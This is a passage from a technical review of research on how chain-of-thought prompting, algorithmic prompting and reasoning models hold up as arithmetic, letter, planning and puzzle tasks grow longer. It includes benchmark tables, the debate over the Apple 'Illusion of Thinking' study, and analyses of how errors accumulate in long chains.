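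Results on DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a passage of text, fit this explanation, since most of its questions are easy to split into simpler ones. On passages about football, Codex scored 73.4% with least-to-most prompting, 62.7% with standard prompting and 59.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On the other passages, it scored 82.5% with least-to-most prompting and 74.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

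A decomposition prompt also has to suit the type of problem. The apple exemplar doesn't show a model how to split a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, so a user needs a new prompt for each kind of task. In effect, the user has to know in advance how to divide the harder problems.

### Leaving nothing to guess

Long addition can be split into steps as easily as a list of words, one column of digits at a time, but ordinary exemplars did not get models to do it reliably. Hattie Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, suspected that the exemplars were too ambiguous. When a worked solution to 182 + 376 shows that 2 + 6 carries 0 and 8 + 7 carries 1, a person recognizes that sums above 9 carry 1. But the text fits other rules equally well, such as that the second column always carries.

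Their remedy, algorithmic prompting, writes out the rule every time the solution uses it. For 182 + 376, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The last digits are 2 and 6, and the carry is 0. The sum is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. Because 8 is below 10, write 8 and carry 0.
2. The remaining digits are 18 and 37, which end in 8 and 7. The sum is 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. Because 15 is at least 10, write 5 and carry 1.
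3. The remaining digits are 1 and 3. The sum is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the answer is 558.

Copying the remaining digits at each step means the model always works on the last digit, so it never has to find, say, the seventh digit from the right. Prompts without the copying did worse, as did prompts that left out how to calculate the carry.

They prompted code-davinci-002 with three addition examples whose answers had up to five digits. They stopped at 19 digits because beyond that the model began to run out of space for its working. The table shows percent accuracy at the greatest length they tested for each task.

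| Task | Length | Best earlier method | Algorithmic prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 19 digits | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Subtraction | 14 digits | 16.7 | 65.6 |
| Multiplication | 7 digits | 5.5 | 79.7 |
| Parity | 20 items | 50.0 | 95.0 |

The parity task is to work out whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. It is another form of the coin-flip task, and guessing would score 50%.

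The addition result is the strongest evidence of length generalization, because the answers were almost four times as long as any in the prompt. The multiplication result is much weaker evidence, because the examples had answers of up to six digits and the test answers were only one digit longer. Most of the gain there must come from doing multiplication better at any length.

The model followed the written procedure closely. When Hattie Zhou and colleagues put a wrong digit into every calculation in the addition exemplars, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Errors in only a few steps did little harm. Whenever the final answer was right, all the intermediate steps were right too. In the GSM8K experiments, by contrast, exemplars with invalid steps preserved most of the gain.

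The contrast fits the idea that exemplars matter most when the task is unfamiliar, since the model has probably seen very few additions written in this format. The scratchpad notation of Nye and colleagues gives this idea some support, because it produced extremely poor results on addition when used as a prompt. The team suggest that the unusual format led the model away from memorized solutions without making the new rules clear enough to replace them.

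Most of the remaining addition errors came in the early steps, when many digits were left to add, and few came in the later steps, after the model had passed the length of the exemplars. The model therefore had more trouble handling a long string of remaining digits than continuing past the length of the exemplars.

The procedures can also be combined. The model did much better at adding many numbers when it was given two exemplars of adding two numbers, one of adding three, and one of turning a multiplication into repeated addition than when it was given only the three-number exemplar. Some of these solutions didn't fit into the model's space, so the team kept only the last completed step and ran the model again from there, which corrected many of the unfinished answers. This works, as least-to-most prompting does, because each step records everything the next one needs.

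The team tested this level of detail on word problems, using 108 GSM8K problems that need only addition and writing the full procedure into some of the exemplars. When the model used the procedure for its own sums, its reasoning about the problem got significantly worse. Stating a plan before the calculation reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

### From the prompt into training

Later researchers put explicit procedures into the training data so users would not have to write them into every prompt. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) collected 88 tasks that can be made longer, including last letters and coin flips, and trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 76 of them. Each training example includes the rules, usually as a short program, and a solution that repeats the relevant rule before every action and records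 how each variable changes.

The team then trained the models briefly on each of the other 12 tasks, using lengths of 1 to 5, and tested them on lengths of 6 to 30. The models did better on these than models trained only on the new task. They also did better when given a few examples in a prompt without further training. The ability to follow a written rule thus carried over to new tasks, although the models had already trained on lengths of up to 15 in the first stage, on different tasks.

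*The Imitation Game* (2025) compares two kinds of training text for the same 7-billion-parameter model. One consists of chains that imitate an algorithm step by step. The other consists of chains written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With equal amounts of data, the model scored as follows:

| Chains used for training | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step algorithm | 98.0 | 94.2 | 90.0 |
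| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.2 | 67.2 | 61.8 |

The two declines are similar, at 8 and 10 points, although the paper describes the second as sharp. The main difference already appears on the short problems. The explicit chains made the model much more accurate overall, but the table is only weak evidence that they also made it less sensitive to length.

### Similar tests on newer models

Researchers have since lengthened the letter task for newer models too, among them GPT-4-Turbo. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested four small open models, with worked demonstrations in the prompt and new names and numbers in every problem to reduce the chance that the models had seen it before. At the greatest length for each of these four tasks, the models scored:

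| Model | 50 coin flips | Last letters of 10 words | Adding and subtracting 50 numbers | 3-digit × 6-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 51.2 | 20.7 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 53.0 | 92.6 | 25.3 |

Small models have improved a lot since 2022, when PaLM 8B got 0.2% of four-word lists right. Two models of this size now solve more than half of the ten-word lists, which is better than the much larger Codex did with chain-of-thought prompting, although the words and prompts were different. The typical mistake is still in joining the letters. Such errors made up more than half of all errors on the ten-word lists for every model, and all of them for Qwen3-8B.

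The number of steps alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Qwen3-8B tracked a coin through 50 possible flips almost without error, but it failed on nearly half of the ten-word lists. The coin has only two states to track, while the list task requires the model to reproduce in full a string of letters that grows with every word. Multiplication also involves fewer steps than the coin task, but each step is harder.

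Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its ordinary mode, without the long chains of thought it can also produce. They suggest that reinforcement learning may explain the model's lead over the other three. The scores therefore measure classic chain-of-thought prompting on small models and probably underestimate what a reasoning model can do.

Larger models from 2026 also lost accuracy on long inputs in a much simpler test. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) reports results for GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The prompt gave instructions and a few examples for a letter task and a number task. In both, the last item of a sequence is a query about the items before it. On the number task, every model scored below 50% with 32 items and below 10% with 100. On the letter task, all scored above 88% with 32 items and above 65% with 100.

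Each question takes a single look-up, so errors can't have built up over many steps. The models had trouble finding the right item in a long sequence, and the kind of query mattered more than the length. A model has to do similar look-ups whenever a step in a chain of thought uses something from the question or from an earlier step. A longer problem can therefore make each step harder and also add more steps.

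## Planning and puzzle tests of increasing size

In a planning puzzle, the solver has to choose every action, and each choice changes which actions are possible afterwards. Joining letters and adding digits require no such choices because they repeat one simple operation. Researchers can also make planning puzzles any size. One program generates new problems with, say, 3 to 20 objects, another checks each proposed solution move by move, and researchers plot accuracy against size.

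Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that only about 10% of GSM8K's problems take more than five steps, too few to show how accuracy changes as problems get longer. Newly generated puzzles also reduce the risk that a model has seen the test questions in training, although it may still have read a lot about that type of puzzle.

### Moving blocks

Most of this research uses Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, unstack one from another, or stack one on another. It holds one block at a time and can't lift or build on a block that has another on top.

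Suppose block B is on block A, and block C is on the table. The goal is a stack with B at the bottom, A on B and C on A. This plan works:

1. Unstack B from A.
2. Put down B.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

The solver could also legally start by stacking C on B, but that buries A under two blocks and has to be undone. A checking program accepts a plan only if every action is legal when it occurs and the final arrangement meets the goal.

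Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. A person who knows this procedure can solve a problem with 50 blocks as reliably as one with three, though more slowly, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a model can take a general procedure from a prompt and keep applying it.

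### Five prompts, from general to narrow

Stechly's team wanted to know how closely worked examples have to match the problem. They used five prompts, each suited to fewer problems than the one before:

1. "Let's think step by step", which suits any problem.
2. A "progression proof", whose exemplars list where every block is before and after each action and explain why the action is legal. This format suits any planning puzzle.
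3. The universal algorithm, whose exemplars take all the towers apart and rebuild them.
4. A stacking recipe, for problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
5. An even narrower recipe, for single stacks in alphabetical order.

The team first tested each prompt on the class of problems it was meant for, and found a meaningful improvement only on the narrowest classes. They then tried the prompts on 261 "table-to-stack" problems, the class that the stacking recipe covers. These need very little planning, since the solver just finds the bottom block and adds the others in the order the goal gives. The goal stacks had 3 to 20 blocks, while the stacking examples had two or three. The table shows the percentage of valid plans.

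| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General Blocksworld exemplars, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking exemplars, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking recipe | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

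The "step by step" instruction, which had quadrupled GSM8K scores in 2022, helped GPT-4 solve about three more of the 261 problems, while the stacking recipe helped it solve about 145 more.

With every prompt, accuracy dropped steeply as the stacks got taller, and Stechly and colleagues report that the benefit did not extend beyond a handful of blocks. GPT-4's average suggests that this is slightly overstated. If the problems were spread evenly over the 18 heights, solving all the stacks of up to 12 blocks and no taller ones would give an average of only 56%, so GPT-4 must have built some stacks several times as tall as those in its exemplars.

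Taking a majority vote over five sampled chains per problem lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score with the stacking recipe from 40.6% to 24.5% and raised Claude's slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. On most problems the five samples gave five different plans, so there was no majority and the team picked one at random. Correct answers are much less likely to match when they are lists of 30 actions than when they are single numbers.

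### Longer versions of older tasks

The team also extended three tasks from earlier chain-of-thought research and tested GPT-4-Turbo on them, with 40 problems at each length. In the arithmetic task, the model simplifies nested expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9. These are average scores over all lengths:

| Task | Lengths | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked exemplars |
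| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips | 1 to 28 people | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Last letters | 1 to 20 words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 |
| Nested arithmetic | 1 to 29 operations | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 |

The model generalized well on the coin task. With the exemplars from Wei's team, it made no mistakes on one to four possible flips and first scored below 90% at 31. Stechly's team discount this result because the task requires little more than counting. Even so, the model followed the procedure reliably on problems about 15 times as long as the exemplars, which showed only two possible flips.

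On the other two tasks, accuracy on long problems fell to about the level of direct answers. Exemplars did no better than the "step by step" instruction alone, which suggests that they weren't supplying the procedure. But they helped when the prompt also explained that every intermediate result has a single digit. Arithmetic accuracy was then 69.3% with exemplars and 42.8% with the instruction.

On long word lists, even the wrong chain-of-thought answers were closer to the correct string than direct answers were, and they contained the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that chains of thought change the style of the output and do not teach an algorithm. But Codex had failed on long lists in much the same way in 2022, finding every letter and then joining them incorrectly, and a model that finds the last letter of each of 15 words has carried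 out most of the procedure.

### Pattern or procedure?

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* concludes that models match patterns in worked examples rather than learn general procedures from them, so a prompt works only if the problem looks almost the same as the examples. The steep drop in performance on larger problems supports this, as does the failure of the broader prompts on the broader classes of problems.

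The results for the universal algorithm fit the team's conclusions less well. The team write that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the stacking recipe's improvement, yet the universal algorithm raised GPT-4's score by 47.5 points, compared with 55.5 for the stacking recipe. Claude did considerably better with the universal algorithm than with the stacking recipe. In the team's defense, a table-to-stack problem has no towers to take apart, so it requires only the easier half of the algorithm. But the model had to recognize this, because the exemplars started from other arrangements.

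The universal algorithm and the progression proof used the same example problems, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reasoning. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with the universal algorithm and 6.9% with the progression proof, which is correct and extremely detailed but justifies each action without showing how to choose the next one. On GSM8K, by contrast, exemplars with invalid reasoning had preserved most of the gain. The content of the examples evidently mattered much more in Blocksworld, which is what we would expect if models rely on exemplars mainly for procedures they don't already know well.

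A better prompt also raised the score on general Blocksworld problems. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) gave GPT-4 exemplars that show a search, including wrong turns and returns to an earlier position. Accuracy rose from 35% with ordinary chains of thought to 45%. When the exemplars also restated the positions of the blocks periodically, it reached 82%, slightly above the 78% that people achieve. The largest Llama 3.1 model improved from 25% to 77%, but the smallest only from 4% to 5%. So GPT-4 could plan far better than the earlier prompts had suggested, and losing track of the blocks had been a large part of its difficulty. These scores are averages on a standard benchmark, so they don't show how the improved prompt would do on much larger problems.

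A drop in accuracy on larger problems doesn't by itself show that a model failed to learn the procedure. Suppose a model has learned the correct procedure for building a stack but carries out each action correctly only 97% of the time. A three-block stack takes four actions, so the model builds 89% of these stacks correctly (0.97⁴). A 20-block stack takes 38 actions, and the success rate falls to 31%. A model that had only imitated short examples could show a similar decline.

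Stechly's team tried to separate these explanations in the arithmetic task. Only 118 different calculations with two single-digit numbers give a single-digit result, so the team tested five models on all of them. All five, including the small Llama 3 8B, got every calculation right. The team concluded that accumulating errors could not explain the failures, and that the models must not have learned the algorithm.

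This rules out calculation errors as the main cause, but not other mistakes in carrying out the steps. To simplify a long expression, a model also has to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else unchanged, perhaps 29 times. Working out 5 + 1 on its own requires neither skill, and only studies that follow a model's steps inside a long chain can measure them.

### A reasoning model plans with blocks

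OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had tested it on PlanBench, their benchmark of planning problems. Its standard Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and plans take 2 to 16 actions. A second version replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, and a third replaces them with random strings. The puzzles are the same in all three versions, but the renamed text no longer resembles anything written about blocks.

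| Problems | Best ordinary model (%) | o1-preview (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| The same, with misleading names | below 5 | 52.8 |
| The same, with random strings | 0 | 37.3 |
| 6 to 20 blocks | not tested | 23.6 |

The improvement on small problems was very large, and part of it remained when the names were changed, so o1-preview was not just recalling solved examples. But it solved only 26 of 110 larger problems with plans of 20 to 40 actions, and most of those 26 had plans shorter than 28. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that performance began to decline at plans of just over 10 actions. They also tested o1-preview on a second puzzle, Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. It solved 94% of the problems with normal names and 52% with random ones.

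o1-preview was poor at recognizing that a problem has no solution. Of 100 small problems with an impossible demand added, it identified 27 as impossible and gave a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with less than $2 for the ordinary models. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 small problems correctly in about a quarter of a second each.

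The low score on larger problems may partly reflect a limit on how much reasoning o1-preview could produce. The amount leveled off as plans got longer, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the early release had a cap. If so, the model might have solved more of these problems with a higher cap, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a team at Apple published the best-known study of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

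| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 when N = 3 |
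| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, in a set order | Roughly proportional to N |

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long reasoning switched on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at every size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, both kinds scored almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse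 at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

The number of moves alone doesn't explain these failures. Claude could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, typically breaking a rule by the fourth of 11 crossings. Shojaee's team suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web.

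The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop in length was most pronounced in o3-mini. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Both findings can be interpreted in more than one way. Shojaee and colleagues see the shorter chains as a basic limit on how reasoning scales, while *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes them as a sign that the models had implicitly recognized they could not finish. It is also unclear whether longer chains would have helped. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 has a best reasoning length for each mathematics problem and is much less accurate when its chains exceed that length.

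The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is a standard programming exercise, so the models could probably already produce it and would gain little from being given it. The team therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the pseudocode they supplied tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still has to search, so the test did not isolate the ability to carry out prescribed steps.

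### Limits, impossible puzzles and code

Lawsen (2025) quickly replied to the paper with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, the reply went viral, and Lawsen later explained that he had meant it as obvious satire. The reply still made some serious points.

One criticism was that some answers were too long for the models to write. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks need about 82,000. The Claude and DeepSeek models were limited to 64,000 tokens, so they could not have passed the 13-disk test. Shojaee's team accepted this criticism and left puzzles with more than 12 disks out of a revised version of their paper.

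The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came well before the limit, but argued that the models were cutting their answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That would explain incomplete lists of moves, but not the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

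River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original paper counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The models still do poorly after this correction, since they mostly failed even on solvable puzzles with three or more pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a reliable percentage. The models therefore knew the method but failed when they had to write out the moves themselves. Shojaee's team replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test whether a model can work through the steps itself. The two sides largely agree about what the models can do, but disagree about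 whether writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake is part of reasoning or only a test of stamina.

Lawsen also raises the possibility that errors accumulate. Even if each token is correct 99.99% of the time, an answer of 10,000 tokens is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Shojaee's team tested one version of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so that it always chose the most likely token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But this test removes only the errors caused by an unlucky draw, because a model can still assign the highest probability to a wrong move.

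Shojaee and colleagues also pointed out that the first wrong move comes early in the solution. A constant error rate would produce the same pattern. If 2% of moves are wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 moves on average, however long the puzzle is, and a model completes all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time. But at that error rate, a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, and Claude almost always succeeded. Individual moves must therefore have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Claude's results with larger puzzles were also erratic. It sometimes made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

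### Larger plans in 2026

Newer models start to fail at much larger problem sizes. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems from eight planning puzzles, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems. The results include a model from 2026. The models had no tools, so they had to write out every action themselves.

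| Solver | All 360 problems | 45 Blocksworld problems | All 360, with random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 19 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 29 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best of three leading planning programs, each of which had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor. GPT-5 produced one correct plan with 1,729 actions. Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when the names in them were replaced with random ones. It often recognized the puzzle anyway, so part of its success may come from familiarity, but it did almost as well on four puzzles that it never identified. The planning programs did clearly better on some puzzles, such as one about coordinating planetary rovers, where they solved up to 34 problems and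 Gemini solved 16.

Corrêa and colleagues also read the Gemini models' reasoning and found that in Blocksworld, a model often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch. Stechly's exemplars were meant to teach GPT-4 this same universal algorithm. The Gemini models used it even though the two examples in their prompt came from other puzzles.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examined how much reasoning such plans take. The prompt contained the rules of Blocksworld and one solved example. In one of the smaller problems, block b3 has seven blocks on top of it, and the goal is to put b3 on block b16, which has three. Moving each of these ten blocks to the table takes two actions, as does moving b3 onto b16, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per action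 in the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 tokens for this problem. The ratio stayed about the same as the problems grew.

Gemini 3 Pro's chains kept getting longer as the plans did, unlike the shrinking chains of 2025, and its failures were concentrated among the longest chains. It found shortest plans for stacks of more than 100 blocks taken from as many towers, then began to fail on some problems while still solving others of similar size. Across the whole test, Bohnet and colleagues report valid plans for about 58% of the problems. They describe the successful plans as optimal, but their later comparison counts only 21% of the problems as solved with a shortest plan, so the claim of near-perfect efficiency should be treated with some caution.

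Models still fail on large enough puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the Apple team's design to nine puzzles and again reports that reasoning breaks down as they grow. But the size at which this happens depends on the model, how long its answer can be, and whether it is allowed to write code. That size is also a poor guide to what a model can do on other tasks. By December 2026, leading models were solving open research problems in mathematics, which are far harder than the Tower of Hanoi.

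Reported failures on puzzles can also go out of date within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested general-purpose models on difficult sudokus and mazes. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles of each type. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always solved hard puzzles of one type, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, in less than a minute using a few thousand tokens. The two Snowflake sets differed, but the April set included puzzles with extra clues. Another set, Sudoku-Extreme, was much harder for the newer models.

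## Where chains of reasoning go wrong

The simplest explanation of the decline is that every step carries a small risk of error and a longer chain takes that risk more often. Suppose a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability p whatever happened at the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. Then the whole chain is right with probability

pⁿ.

At p = 0.99, the chance that every step is correct is 90% for a chain of 10 steps and 37% for one of 100. On this account, a model is equally accurate at each step of short and long problems, and it fails more often on long ones only because they have more steps.

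### Testing the formula

Codex's last-letter scores allow a test, because the task stays the same while the lists grow from 4 to 12 words. With two chain-of-thought exemplars, Codex got 84.2% of the four-word lists right. If each word counts as one step, p is the fourth root of 0.842, or about 0.958. The table compares the scores this value predicts for longer lists with Codex's actual scores.

| Words | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) | p implied by the observed score |
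| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | (used to set p) | 84.2 | 0.958 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 69.2 | 0.940 |
| 8 | 70.9 | 50.2 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 39.8 | 0.912 |
| 12 | 59.7 | 31.8 | 0.909 |

With 500 lists at each length, chance can't explain a gap of 28 points. Independent errors at a constant rate account for part of the decline, but Codex also becomes less reliable per word as the list grows.

Counting each word as one step is only an approximation. The chain has a short step for each word, which finds its last letter, and then one step that joins all the letters. Denny Zhou and colleagues print five failed chains, one for each length, and only the joining went wrong in all five. This suggests that most of the risk comes from the joining step, which gets harder with every word.

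Least-to-most prompting breaks up that step so that each word adds one letter to an existing string. The formula is more accurate here. From 94.0% at four words, it predicts 83.1% at 12, and Codex scored 74.0%. The 9-point gap may come from having to copy an ever longer string.

The formula closely fits Codex's chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K problems with two, three and four steps, which imply per-step accuracies (p) of 0.876, 0.876 and 0.878. Codex scored 39.1% on problems with five or more steps, which matches the formula only if those problems average about seven steps. A p of 0.876 means that about one step in eight goes wrong, but Codex did not get one in eight sums wrong at the size found in grade-school problems. The close fit therefore doesn't show what the errors are, and identifying them requires reading the chains.

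### What readers found in wrong chains

Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen chains from GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B got wrong, and sorted them by the change needed to correct the reasoning.

| Change needed | Share of chains | Example of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redo a calculation | 8% | 3 bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose: 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 (it is 600) |
| Correct a number in an equation | 16% | 15 hours a week for 50 weeks: 15 × 30 |
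| Add one step | 22% | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many; the answer for both is 40 |
| Rewrite much of the chain | 54% | 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver: 110 − 30 = 80 silver, so 30 gold (it is 70) |

Of the wrong chains, 46% were nearly right and 54% had major errors, almost always a misunderstanding of the problem. Eight of the 27 chains with major errors also contained statements that did not follow from earlier ones or that contradicted basic knowledge. Calculation errors alone were the rarest cause of failure, although another 34% of the wrong chains had a calculation error alongside some other error.

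The team also read 45 wrong chains from PaLM 62B. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding and 18 to a missing step. The other 7 had errors such as invented facts, repetition and wrong numbers. The larger PaLM 540B solved many of the problems in each group. In one problem, four schools each send two basketball teams of five players, with a coach for each team. The smaller model counted 40 players but added only 4 coaches. The larger one worked out that each school sends 10 players and 2 coaches, and got 48 people.

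These models were weak by later standards, but the Plan-and-Solve team found a similar pattern in text-davinci-003, where misunderstandings far outnumbered calculation errors. On word problems, then, reasoning usually fails because the model misunderstood a step or left one out. Wei and colleagues did not sort their chains by length, so their readings don't show whether such errors become more common per step in longer problems.

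The formula also assumes that one error spoils the answer, which is roughly true on GSM8K. Of 50 chains with correct answers, only one or two (the paper gives both figures) reached them by luck. In the printed example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that 12 were in the cave and gave 12 as its answer, which happens to be the number left outside too. Luck matters much more when there are only two possible answers. In the coin task, for example, a model that misses two flips still ends up on the correct side.

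### Tracing errors through a calculation

Checking chains by hand is slow, and readers have to judge which mistake came first. In arithmetic, a program can find the first mistake because every correct intermediate value is known. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a calculation as a computation graph. Each node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. The graph's depth is the length of the longest path from the input to the answer.

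For 7 × 49, a slightly simplified graph has four layers after the input:

| Layer | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Input | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | From 63: write 3, carry 6 |
| 3 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | 34 followed by 3 gives 343 |

Suppose a model multiplying 49 by 7 writes 7 × 9 = 56. Dziri and colleagues call this a local error, because the model made a wrong computation from correct inputs. The model then writes 6, carries 5, adds 28 + 5 = 33 and answers 336. Those four values are propagation errors, because the model computed each one correctly from a wrong input. If it had written 28 + 5 = 34 instead, it would have reached the correct value through a wrong computation, which they call a restoration error.

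Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero for five-digit numbers. Worked examples with written steps raised GPT-4's scores at most sizes, but accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. In the written solutions, nearly all values computed within a few steps of the input were fully correct, but that proportion dropped towards zero for values more steps away. Errors carried forward from earlier steps usually outnumbered new mistakes made from correct values.

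The split between the two kinds of error doesn't establish Dziri and colleagues' conclusion that the models had memorized single operations and could not combine them into a correct procedure. In the example above, one slip in the first layer produced four propagation errors. A model that had learned long multiplication but occasionally slipped would produce the same surplus of propagation errors. These errors are by definition steps carried out correctly, so the surplus is, if anything, what we would expect from accumulating slips.

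In the same study, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplications written out step by step, then tested it on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from that training. Of its correct final answers, 82.3% followed a solution with at least one error. A model that relied on its written steps should rarely reach the right answer after making an error. The team suspect that it had memorized many products from its original training text, where finished products are common and worked steps are rare. Counting errors in the written steps can therefore overstate how much they affect the final answer.

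### Carrying out a plan that is given

Multiplication requires both knowing what to do next and doing it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested only the second ability, with a task that requires no planning and no recall of facts from training. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn, the prompt names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the words are "apple" (12), "chair" (−30) and "river" (45), in that order, the correct totals are 12, −18 and 27.

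The team first worked out what the simple formula implies. If each step is right with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln s / ln p.

If each step is independently correct with probability p, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a benchmark of short questions, therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

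Real models fell well short of this. The team tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them give each total directly. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect at the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The accuracy of individual steps fell as the run went on. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce this result, which doesn't match a nearly perfect start.

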